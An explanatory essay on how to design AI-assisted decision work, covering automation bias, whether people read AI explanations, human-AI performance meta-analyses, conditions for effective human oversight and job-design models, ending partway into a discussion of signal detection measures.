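# Designing AI-assisted decision work so that people engage, improve and take responsibility

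## Why giving people more information is not enough

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a recommendation, a score or a draft, and a person has the final say. Such systems suggest diagnoses to doctors, score defendants' risk of reoffending for judges, and rank job applicants for recruiters. Employers and lawmakers usually keep a person in the process so that somebody can catch the system's mistakes and answer for the result. To help that person, designers often add information about how confident the system is, which facts counted for and against its answer, and where it tends to go wrong. This information can help, but a person can have all of it on the screen and still approve a wrong answer.

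Suppose an AI system ranks two hundred applications for one job, proposes ten for interview, and gives the recruiter a score and a few lines of reasons for each. The recruiter can remove names, add names or approve the list unchanged. The employer might want a good shortlist today, a recruiter who judges applicants better next year, or a recruiter who treats the shortlist as their own work, can explain it to a rejected applicant and will correct it if it turns out badly. These aims can conflict. A recruiter who approves every list from an excellent system gets good shortlists but probably learns very little. If the recruiter rewrites every list, they may feel that the result is theirs but interview worse candidates.

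The decision-maker is the person who makes or approves an AI-assisted decision, here the recruiter. Engagement means forming and applying one's own judgement to a case rather than passing on the AI's answer. Decision quality is how good the final decisions are by some stated standard, however much the person or the AI contributed. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. A high override rate does not prove engagement, because people can reject good advice without thinking about it. Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong.

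Accountability is also different from ownership. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a manager, court or regulator. Ownership is the decision-maker's own sense that a decision and its results are theirs. An employer can impose accountability by instruction, but ownership is harder to create. A recruiter who must answer for a list that a machine wrote may feel no ownership of it.

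### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea is older than current AI and comes largely from aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two errors that result from it. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

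In Skitka's first study, 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students beforehand that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

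Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. On the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the gauges or the map in front of them contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six.

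Lack of information cannot explain this. The correct reading was on the same screen every time, and afterwards every aided student correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. The students also knew that the aid was fallible. They guessed that it prompted them correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they followed it anyway. Their tracking on the joystick task was no better than the unaided group's, and they found the session equally difficult, which suggests that they were not spending the saved attention on that task.

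Yet the aided students did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided students. By Skitka's figures, the aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gains and losses would cancel out once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. This is a rough estimate, and people might well check more when an aid fails more often. But a count of missed errors alone is a poor guide to whether an aid is worth having, because it leaves out the correct responses the aid adds.

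The participants were students working for course credit in a simulator, not pilots, and Skitka could not compare commission errors between the two groups because only one group had an aid to follow. But the omission result has a proper control group, and the difference is very large.

### Do people use explanations?

Skitka's aid gave instructions without reasons. Reasons might have helped, because a decision-maker who can see why a system recommends something can also see when the reason is bad. This is the main hope behind explainable AI, a field that builds methods for showing how a model reached its output. A common form of explanation lists the facts about a case and shows how strongly each one counted towards the model's answer.

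An explanation can help only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that participants often gave explanations little attention, although the researchers had assumed that they would read them. Participants recruited online predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing the suggestion of an AI that was right about 11 of them. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the option that contradicted both the AI's suggestion and the data. Of the participants who were shown this instruction, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

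The 87% figure is less worrying than it looks, because the instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. People who barely glanced at the explanations were also no less accurate than people who took their time.

Participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. They looked at the AI's reasons when its answer surprised them. This is quite a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves almost no protection against mistakes that the person and the AI both make. If a recruiter and the system both favour candidates from a certain university, the recruiter will have no reason to read the system's explanation for recommending one.

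When the AI disagreed with people, explanations helped them tell good advice from bad only a little, at best. Across all conditions, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Text explanations were the most persuasive form for people with no previous experience of AI, but persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with some experience of AI did better, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not formally test these breakdowns, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

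Explanations can make people easier to persuade without making them better at judging. This may be because explanations set off several reactions at once, as *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) proposed. In the paper's online experiment, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI that the researchers had set to be right exactly half the time. About half the participants saw explanations. Afterwards, all the participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome.

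Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The more transparent people found it, the more they trusted its competence and the more responsibility they placed on it. Both attitudes were associated with switching from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. But with trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made this error less often. In the fitted model, that direct association was -0.26 and the associations through trust and responsibility totalled +0.43, so perceived transparency had a net association of +0.17 with following wrong advice.

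That suggests, but does not show, that explanations made decisions worse. Matschak and colleagues assigned only the explanations at random, so the links from transparency to trust, responsibility and error are correlations among the same people's answers and choices. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was about 0.1, too weak to distinguish from chance with 200 participants. The stakes were also low, and the AI was right only half the time, which few employers would accept in a system they bought. The experiment does suggest how explanations could undermine the employer's third aim, that people take responsibility. If reasons on the screen make the system seem like a colleague who has thought the matter through, the person may feel that it shares responsibility for the decision.

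### Person and AI together

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 65.5% of the time alone and 72.3% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 73% of cases. The AI's help made participants more accurate, but their involvement brought no visible improvement over the AI alone.

That result is common. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, where 0.5 counts as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review, reports a case in which the AI was 73% accurate, the person with the AI 69% and the person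 alone 55%.

The average includes gains from combining people with AI when the person was the stronger partner (g = +0.46) and losses when the AI was stronger (g = -0.54), as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts. The kind of task also mattered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the 2022–23 experiments taken alone showed no overall effect. In 2024, it was reasonable to hope that the loss was specific to older systems and would fade.

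*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier meta-analysis on experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier set. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The two main results were similar to the earlier ones. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = -0.35). The second figure deserves more caution because only 54 experiments measured the AI on its own. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a given personnel department.

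In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were. Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Gains over people working alone were also larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

This last finding is the best evidence here in favour of explanations, and it seems to contradict the two experiments above. But the comparison was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Even if the finding holds, it could be mainly because explanations make people more willing to follow the AI. That should raise performance wherever the AI is better than the person, which is common in decision tasks, without helping anyone spot the cases in which the AI is wrong. When most of the advice is good, a higher average therefore doesn't show that people have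 become better at judging it.

### When accepting the AI's answer is good engagement

If the AI is often the stronger partner, then some of the harm in these experiments comes from people overruling it when they should not. In a recent medical study, an AI system diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than physicians did. Microsoft announced the system, MAI-DxO, in October 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The system works through a case step by step, asking for information and ordering tests, and several simulated doctors debate before it settles on a diagnosis. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that it found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard published cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches and 22% when they could not. On emergency department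 cases, the score was 80% against 47%.

Suppose the system is right in 83% of cases and one of these physicians in 36%. If their errors were unrelated, only the system would be right in about 53% of cases and only the physician in about 6%. So when exactly one of them is right, it would be the system nearly nine times out of ten. That share would be even higher if they tend to get the same cases wrong, which seems likely. A physician who reviewed the system's diagnoses and overrode one in five, choosing no better than chance, would lower accuracy from 83% to about 74%.

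Overrides therefore improve decision quality only if the person is right more often than the AI in the cases they override, though not necessarily overall. A physician at 36% could still help a lot by catching the few cases where the system has misread a scan or used another patient's notes, but cannot assume that the system is wrong whenever they disagree with it.

Physicians who accept most of the system's answers can still be engaged. Suppose one physician reads the case, forms a view, sees that the system disagrees, looks for anything it may have missed and concludes that it is more likely to be right on this sort of case. Another approves the answer without examining the case. Both give the patient the same diagnosis, so the quality of the decision is the same. But the first physician has thought about the case and whose answer to trust, would have had a chance of noticing if the notes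 belonged to the wrong patient, and can explain the diagnosis afterwards. A separate and serious worry is whether physicians who mostly accept the system's answers can keep the skill that such judgement depends on.

The study does not justify deferring to the AI in every clinic. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients; a hospital study is to follow. The physicians were generalists and internists, 박 reports, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases in real hospitals. The gap might be much smaller against a team of specialists, which would change the calculations above.

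Published medical cases have known diagnoses, so anyone can count how often the physician's system is right. The recruiter has no such check, because nobody knows which of the two hundred applicants would do the job well, and most of those the recruiter rejects will never get the chance to show that the list was wrong about them. Without a measured track record, the recruiter cannot know how much to defer to the system.

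### Four conditions, one of which is information

In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on combining people with AI concentrates on making models interpretable, adjusting users' trust and designing interfaces, and that these are only some of the factors that determine whether a combination works. They base their argument on workshops and reading, without new data, and they would add a long list of other factors. A group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists gives a tighter account of what is missing.

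Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what has to be true of a person who supervises an AI system if the supervision is to reduce risk. The question has legal weight, because the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. They answer with four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter must be able to change the list, and the change must stick. If the hiring manager always reverts to the original ranking, the recruiter has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
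- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role is for. A recruiter who cares only about clearing the queue by Friday fails here, however well informed.

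Each is necessary on this account. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This gives the employer's third aim some support from outside psychology. It would be unfair as well as useless to blame a recruiter for a bad shortlist that they had no real power to change or no means of understanding.

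Sterz and colleagues then identify which of the four conditions each of sixteen features of systems, people and workplaces usually helps or hinders. Explanations and other ways of making the system understandable help only with epistemic access, as does presenting inputs and outputs in a form that people can interpret. Training can help with all four conditions. Good job design helps with three, and here they point to the job characteristics model from work psychology, which links motivation to features such as variety and autonomy. Time pressure harms epistemic access, and in extreme cases it also removes causal power because the chance to intervene passes before the person can act.

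These markings are the researchers' considered judgement and have not been tested. They also concern only risk reduction, which is narrower than decision quality, since an overseer might prevent every disaster and still approve mediocre shortlists. But they fit the experiments fairly well. Skitka's students had working buttons and gauges that were always right, yet on most of the misleading events they did not act on what the gauges showed. Spillner and colleagues' participants were given explanations and spent only a few seconds on many of them. Information helps with only one of the conditions, epistemic access, and even that depends on somebody paying attention, and so on the conditions that information does not affect.

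Sterz and colleagues give an example from hiring of how the conditions can fail. A recruiter must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI's ranking. The recruiter sees from the AI's explanations that it has marked down a group of applicants unfairly. The only remedy is to invite some people who look weaker on paper, but the recruiter's manager judges recruiters by how strong their interviewees look. The recruiter knows what is wrong and has the power to correct it, but still has a good reason to approve the list.

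## Dividing the work so that the person has a whole job

The obstacle for that recruiter is the job itself, so they do not need another explanation on the screen. Work design is the content and organisation of a job's tasks, activities, relationships and responsibilities, and installing an AI system changes most of these at once. The system takes over some tasks, and the remaining tasks become somebody's job, even if nobody has asked whether they make a sensible one.

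Early designers of automation gave machines as much of the work as they could and gave people the "left over" tasks, mainly watching the machine, as Parker and Grote recount in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (2020). In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this goes wrong. Designers make mistakes that somebody has to catch. The tasks that are hard to automate are often the difficult ones, and they become harder still for a person who no longer does the easy ones. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

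A person who approves AI output has a steady flow of new cases. But if the system is right nine times in ten, they spend most of the day confirming answers that needed no change, and the wrong ones may look much like the rest.

AI may also take over the parts of the job that people like. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks familiar from their jobs, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI could soon do or greatly speed up. Workers linked those tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, meeting people and building relationships. The ratings describe tasks as people do them today, so they cannot show how anyone will feel once AI arrives. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 employees in IT,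 services and healthcare and found that the effect they expected AI to have on their job satisfaction varied with their occupation.

The same technology can lead to quite different jobs. Parker and Grote describe a 1986 study by Barley, who found that the arrival of CT scanners gave radiological technologists more power in one hospital, while radiologists stayed central in another. So employers have a choice about how to design jobs around a technology, and to make it well they need a way to tell a good job from a bad one.

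### Five features of a job

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, gave the most influential answer, the job characteristics model. It starts with five features:

- Skill variety: how many different activities and skills the job requires.
- Task identity: how far the person completes a whole piece of work, from beginning to end, with a visible outcome.
- Task significance: how much the job affects the lives or work of other people.
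- Autonomy: how much freedom the person has to schedule the work and decide how to do it.
- Feedback: how far doing the work gives the person direct and clear information about how well they are doing it.

The first three features make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, because these depend on their own efforts and decisions rather than on a boss's instructions or a manual. Feedback gives them knowledge of the results. Meaningfulness, responsibility and knowledge of results are the model's three psychological states, and motivation comes from having all of them together. When people learn that they themselves have done well at something they care about, they feel good, and that reward makes them try to do well again. When they do badly, they don't get this reward, and may try harder next time.

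Approving AI output can break this cycle in several places. A person who approves a correct decision may not know whether they did well or the system did, and may never learn that the decision was correct. The feeling of responsibility in the model is also close to ownership, so the model helps explain whether people will stand behind a result as well as how hard they will work for it.

Hackman and Oldham expected richer jobs to motivate people more if those people strongly wanted to learn and develop at work, and their data mostly supported this. But even the quarter of employees with the least desire to learn and develop tended to respond positively to richer jobs.

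They combined the five features, each rated from 1 to 7, into a motivating potential score:

Motivating potential score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The score runs from 1 to 343. The formula averages the first three features, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It then multiplies that average by the ratings for autonomy and feedback, so a job that lacks either scores low however strong its other features are. A job rated 1 for skill variety and 7 for everything else scores 245, but a job rated 1 for feedback and 7 for everything else scores 49.

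In an invented example, a case handler in a council office interviews applicants for hardship grants, checks their documents, decides on the award, writes the letter and hears about any appeal. Then the office buys an AI system that reads the file, proposes an award and drafts the letter, and the handler's job becomes approving its output. A year later, the office redesigns the job so that each handler follows their own applicants from the first conversation to the end of any appeal. The system still reads the documents and proposes an award, but the handler makes the decision and gets a monthly report on which of their awards changed on appeal.

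| | Before AI | Approving AI output | After redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Task identity | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Feedback | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Motivating potential score | 150 | 22 | 107 |
| Simple sum | 28 | 16 | 25 |

The grants matter just as much to applicants throughout, so task significance stays the same, and it does little to make up for the other weaknesses of the approver's job. Feedback contributes most to the recovery. Raising it from 2 to 5 would alone lift the approver's score from 22 to 55, whereas the improvements in variety and identity would lift it only to 32, and the extra autonomy to about 29. Autonomy stays below its old level because handlers must now give a reason when they depart from the system's proposal. The redesign costs money, since a handler who talks to applicants will get through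 fewer claims than one who only clicks "approve".

### Adding works at least as well as multiplying

The formula makes rough ratings look precise. If the approver had rated feedback at 3 instead of 2, the score would have risen from 22 to 33. Hackman and Oldham knew that multiplying ratings compounds measurement errors, and they compared the score with a simple sum of the five ratings, using data from 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The sum predicted people's internal motivation slightly better, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also predicted satisfaction slightly better. They considered the differences too small to matter in practice.

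*A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* later found no evidence for the multiplicative score and recommended adding the ratings instead. The evidence for the features themselves is stronger. Fried and Ferris (1987), in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model*, reviewed nearly 200 studies and pooled many of them in a meta-analysis, which found that the features were related to both people's psychological reactions and their behaviour.

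If the scores for the five features are simply added, the total for the case handler's job falls from 28 to 16 and recovers to 25. The three jobs stay in the same order, but the fall is 43% rather than 85%. An employer could reasonably use the five features as a checklist without multiplying their scores. But there is no longer support for the stronger claim that a job with hardly any feedback or autonomy must be bad whatever else it offers.

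Researchers have tested the psychological states less often than the features. Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet (2000), in *The Importance of the Critical Psychological States in the Job Characteristics Model*, found only 13 studies that had measured the features, the states and the outcomes together, and one study supplied 6,405 of the roughly 9,000 people. A simpler model without the states fitted the pooled data better by the usual statistical measures. Behson and colleagues still defended the states because, in their analysis, skill variety and task significance had almost no direct link with satisfaction or motivation, but both had an indirect link through meaningfulness. Such data cannot establish what causes what. Still, they sensibly warn that extra variety may just mean more kinds of boring work. This would probably happen if the council office asked its approvers to approve three types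 of grant instead of one.

Of the five job features, autonomy had the strongest relationships with the outcomes in both of their models. But the other features also seem to contribute to responsibility, although the original model attributed it to autonomy alone. In Hackman and Oldham's data, the feeling of responsibility correlated about equally with all five (0.34 to 0.37). So an employer who hopes to create ownership by adding an override button, or even by giving people full legal authority to override, is addressing only part of the problem.

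### SMART and the people who supervise AI

The job characteristics model leaves out a lot, including colleagues and workload. Later research filled in these gaps, including *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007). Parker and Knight's more recent SMART model sorts decades of this research under five headings: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable.

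Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, applied SMART to people who supervise AI systems. They held four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience of marking students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks for 41 answers to each of two exercises, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Most still began by marking everything again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything." Another blamed the layout of the answers for a return to old marking habits.

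In a second session, each group sketched the screen it would have liked to use. Faas and colleagues combined SMART with the sketches and discussions to produce twelve considerations for designers.

| SMART heading | What it means | Considerations | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied work that requires different skills and some problem-solving | Skill variety; meaningfulness of the oversight | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
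| Mastery | Knowing what the job is, how it fits in and how well it is going | Understanding of the AI; understanding of one's own role; feedback | A button to change a mark, but none to accept it |
| Autonomous | Control over timing, methods and decisions | Timing autonomy; method autonomy | Tools for sorting and grouping answers |
| Relational | Contact with other people and a sense of contributing to their lives | Relationship to peers; to the people affected; to the AI | A place to share odd answers with other markers |
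| Tolerable | Demands that neither overwhelm the person nor conflict | Role overload; role conflict | Asking the AI to mark again instead of doing it by hand |

The considerations are points for designers to think about rather than rules, partly because they conflict. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it tempted them to go through the answers one by one. Some participants were willing to give up correcting marks directly, and one group proposed asking the AI to mark the answer again. This makes the role clearer and the workload lighter, but it takes away some of the person's causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and leaves them relying on the same system that made the mistake.

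Making the AI friendlier also has a drawback. One group gave it a human name and face, another turned it into a dancing penguin, and some participants wanted a colleague with whom they could share responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that this could lead to bias and overreliance. Their concern fits Matschak and colleagues' car-price experiment, in which people who placed more responsibility on the AI were also more likely to make an error by following it.

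Checking that feels meaningful can also miss mistakes. One participant looked for students whom the AI would wrongly fail, and had a better time than the rest of the group. Another checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. If everyone looked only for wrongly failed students, the AI's overgenerous marks would go unchecked. A university that cares about accurate marks would have to assign some of the unpleasant checking, or at least share it out.

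The participants were all aged 20 to 32 and were designing for a task without serious time pressure. More importantly, the workshops produced opinions and paper sketches, and nobody has shown that people using these designs would catch more errors.

*Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) describes high, medium and low levels of ten job features for people working with AI. These descriptions, called evaluation anchors, draw on the job characteristics model and a later extension of it. For instance, autonomy in decisions is high when people can carry out their own ideas and override the AI completely, medium when they choose from a few options the AI has generated, and low when the AI dictates the decision. A role that consists mainly of monitoring the AI or picking from its options rates low on task variety. A design team could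 check its plans against these descriptions before anyone writes software, which might have helped the council office notice how its plans would affect its case handlers' jobs.

Hamouche and colleagues had not validated the anchors when they published them. A high rating is also not always a good target. For example, a job rates high on problem solving only when the AI provides no solutions. A hospital could therefore raise this rating for its physicians' jobs by hiding the diagnoses of a system as accurate as Microsoft's MAI-DxO. The work might well become more engaging, but more patients would get the wrong diagnosis.

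### Taking choices away

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of autonomy by restricting it. In an online experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose an action, such as landing or flying higher. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving one, two, four or all six available, depending on the group.

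In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. People with a single option could therefore fail only by not choosing in time. In the tenth round every action led to a crash, and the researchers left that round out when they calculated accuracy.

People with one option felt less autonomous than people in every other group, and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The difference in meaningfulness grew over the rounds. The groups with a choice rated the work 0 to 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale after the first round, and 0.5 to 0.7 points higher after the ninth. These differences are modest, but they appeared within a session that typically lasted 40 minutes. Most of the effect came from having any choice at all, since the groups with two, four and six options gave fairly similar ratings.

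The group with one option also decided faster, was more accurate and reported less mental load than the groups with four or six. Motivation, measured by how much fun people had, did not differ between groups. The gain in accuracy follows from the set-up, because the AI was right in every round that counted. If it had been right 80% of the time, people with only its one option could have been right at most 80% of the time, and could not have saved any of the other drones however well they understood the emergency.

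Other studies suggest that people notice when a system takes over decisions. Faas and colleagues describe an experiment by Passalacqua and colleagues on training for an assembly-line task. People felt less autonomous and less motivated when a system chose the best decision for them than when they took part in choosing. In a survey experiment about AI safety systems at work, Nikolova found signs that these systems can improve safety while making jobs worse in ways other than pay.

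People may also take back the control they have lost. In a case study by Strich and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues recount, loan officers entered information into an AI system and told applicants what it had decided. Some began to manipulate the information to influence the decision. They may have had good reasons in individual cases. But this is about the worst way to override a system, because the records show the system's decision based on false information, and nobody can later tell whether the loan officers' judgement was good.

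### From a better job to better decisions

These findings give an employer good reasons to care about the approver's job, but a better job won't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Work Redesign* (Campion, Mumford and colleagues, 2005) lists eight obstacles to redesigning work, including effects on multiple outcomes and trade-offs between approaches. Motivation and decision quality are separate outcomes, and an employer could easily improve one without the other.

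In Hackman and Oldham's own data, the score for a job's motivating potential had a correlation of 0.48 with people's internal motivation, but only 0.24 with managers' ratings of their work. It therefore accounted for about 23% of the variation in motivation and 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with motivation may be too high, because the same questionnaire measured both. The managers' ratings combined effort, quality and quantity, so they don't measure how good people's decisions were. An employee who worked hard but was often wrong could still have been rated quite well.

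Motivation has a clearer effect on work that mainly requires effort. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) describe experiments that made callers more aware of the people who benefited from their work. In one, new callers earned twice as many pledges as a control group in their first week. Callers who try harder can make more calls, or more persuasive ones, but an approver also has to recognise which of the system's answers are wrong.

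In the drone experiment, among people who had a choice of actions, those who found the task more meaningful or more fun were no more accurate. They took slightly longer to decide, by about a tenth of a second or less for each extra point on the rating scale. People who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about 5 percentage points for each extra point. But they rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two statements they rated was about being able to make independent decisions to prevent crashes. Success could easily have made them feel more autonomous, rather than the other way round.

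Some of the best evidence that a fuller role improves results comes from factories. Parker and Grote describe a 1990 study by Wall and colleagues of advanced manufacturing machines, which performed better when operators had the authority to deal with problems than when operators only monitored the machines and specialists handled the problems. Operators with that authority also had higher well-being. The benefit was largest where problems varied a lot. Some of it may have come from having someone on the spot who was allowed to act, which would be a good reason to give operators authority even if it didn't motivate them more.

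More control does not always help. Parker and Grote cite an experiment by Itoh and Inagaki in which a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two designs that gave them the final say. They also describe an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts performed better, were more satisfied and trusted the algorithm more. Part of the improvement may have come from accepting more of the algorithm's good advice, which would still count as a success for the redesign.

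The result depends on how good the person's judgement is. Suppose each claim needs a yes or no decision, and the council's system gets 90 in 100 right. When the handler examines a claim closely, they reverse 60% of the system's wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. If they examine 50 typical claims, they correct three errors and introduce four or five new ones. If a more motivating job leads them to examine all 100, they correct six errors and introduce nine, so the extra effort makes the results worse. But a handler who reversed only 4% of the right decisions would correct six errors and introduce fewer than four, so the office would want that handler to examine as many claims as possible.

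A whole job can change these odds, as well as the amount of effort, because it can give the person information the system lacks. A handler who talks to an applicant may learn that the applicant's partner moved out last week, which isn't in the file. An approver who sees only the file and the system's proposal would not know this. This may partly explain why, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. It also suggests that an office that needs to save time should cut other work before it cuts the conversation with the applicant.

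The office could test this by randomly assigning its claims either to handlers who follow each applicant from start to finish or to handlers who approve from the file. Senior staff could then investigate a sample from both groups, including claims nobody appealed, and decide each one afresh without knowing which group it came from.

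## When and in what form the AI's answer is shown

Even in a well-designed job, somebody has to decide when the AI's answer appears and what it contains. Suppose a doctor examines a mark on a patient's back. The mark is scarred and sometimes bleeds, which suggests basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. But it is also itchy and lopsided and has recently changed colour, which counts against that diagnosis. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) uses a similar example. Suppose also that an AI system diagnoses basal cell carcinoma, but the mark is really a melanoma, which is far more dangerous. The hospital could arrange the doctor's work in at least four ways.

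| Arrangement | What the doctor does | Time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | Reads "basal cell carcinoma", examines the mark, then accepts or rejects the answer | Usually the shortest | Accepting a wrong answer without considering others |
| Own judgement first | Examines the mark, records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's and may switch | A full unaided examination, plus the comparison | Keeping a wrong first answer or giving up a right one |
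| Evidence without a recommendation | Picks possible diagnoses and sees the findings for and against each | Often the longest | Weighing the evidence badly when the AI's own answer was better |
| Support during the examination | Examines the mark while the system points out changes since the last photograph or suggests a test | Spread over the examination, and sometimes shorter overall | Missing what the system does not point out |

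### Forming an answer and judging one

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to what one learned first and adjust too little for what comes later. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably helped, which would explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that radiologists working alone would have got four out of five mammograms wrong.

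A doctor who forms a diagnosis starts from something that needs explaining, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the most likely. Miller argues that a recommendation changes what the doctor is trying to explain. The doctor now asks why the system would call the mark basal cell carcinoma and whether that seems reasonable, rather than what could have caused the mark. The scarring and bleeding seem to fit that diagnosis, so the doctor may never consider melanoma. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, call this backward reasoning, from an answer to the data, as opposed to forward reasoning, from the data to an answer.

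A decision can start with a hunch and still be good. Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An AI's answer could serve as the hunch if the doctor then tries to prove it wrong.

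Recommendations can also change how people judge evidence without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. To analyse the answers, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true cases from false ones and how much evidence they need before they say yes. If H is the share of true cases that a person accepts and F is the share of false cases that they accept, then:

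Sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

Threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

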